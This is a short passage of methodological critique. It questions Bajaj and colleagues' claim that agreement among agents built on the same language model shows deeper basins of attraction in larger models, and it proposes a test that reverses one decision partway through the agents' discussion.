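Bajaj and colleagues interpret the agreement as a sign that larger models have deeper basins of attraction. A chain of four decisions is too short to show this. The order of two steps can matter even in a system without attractors, and agents built on the same model may agree because they would have reached the same judgment separately. A better test would let the agents continue their discussion, reverse one of their decisions partway through, and measure how often the group returns to its original verdict.
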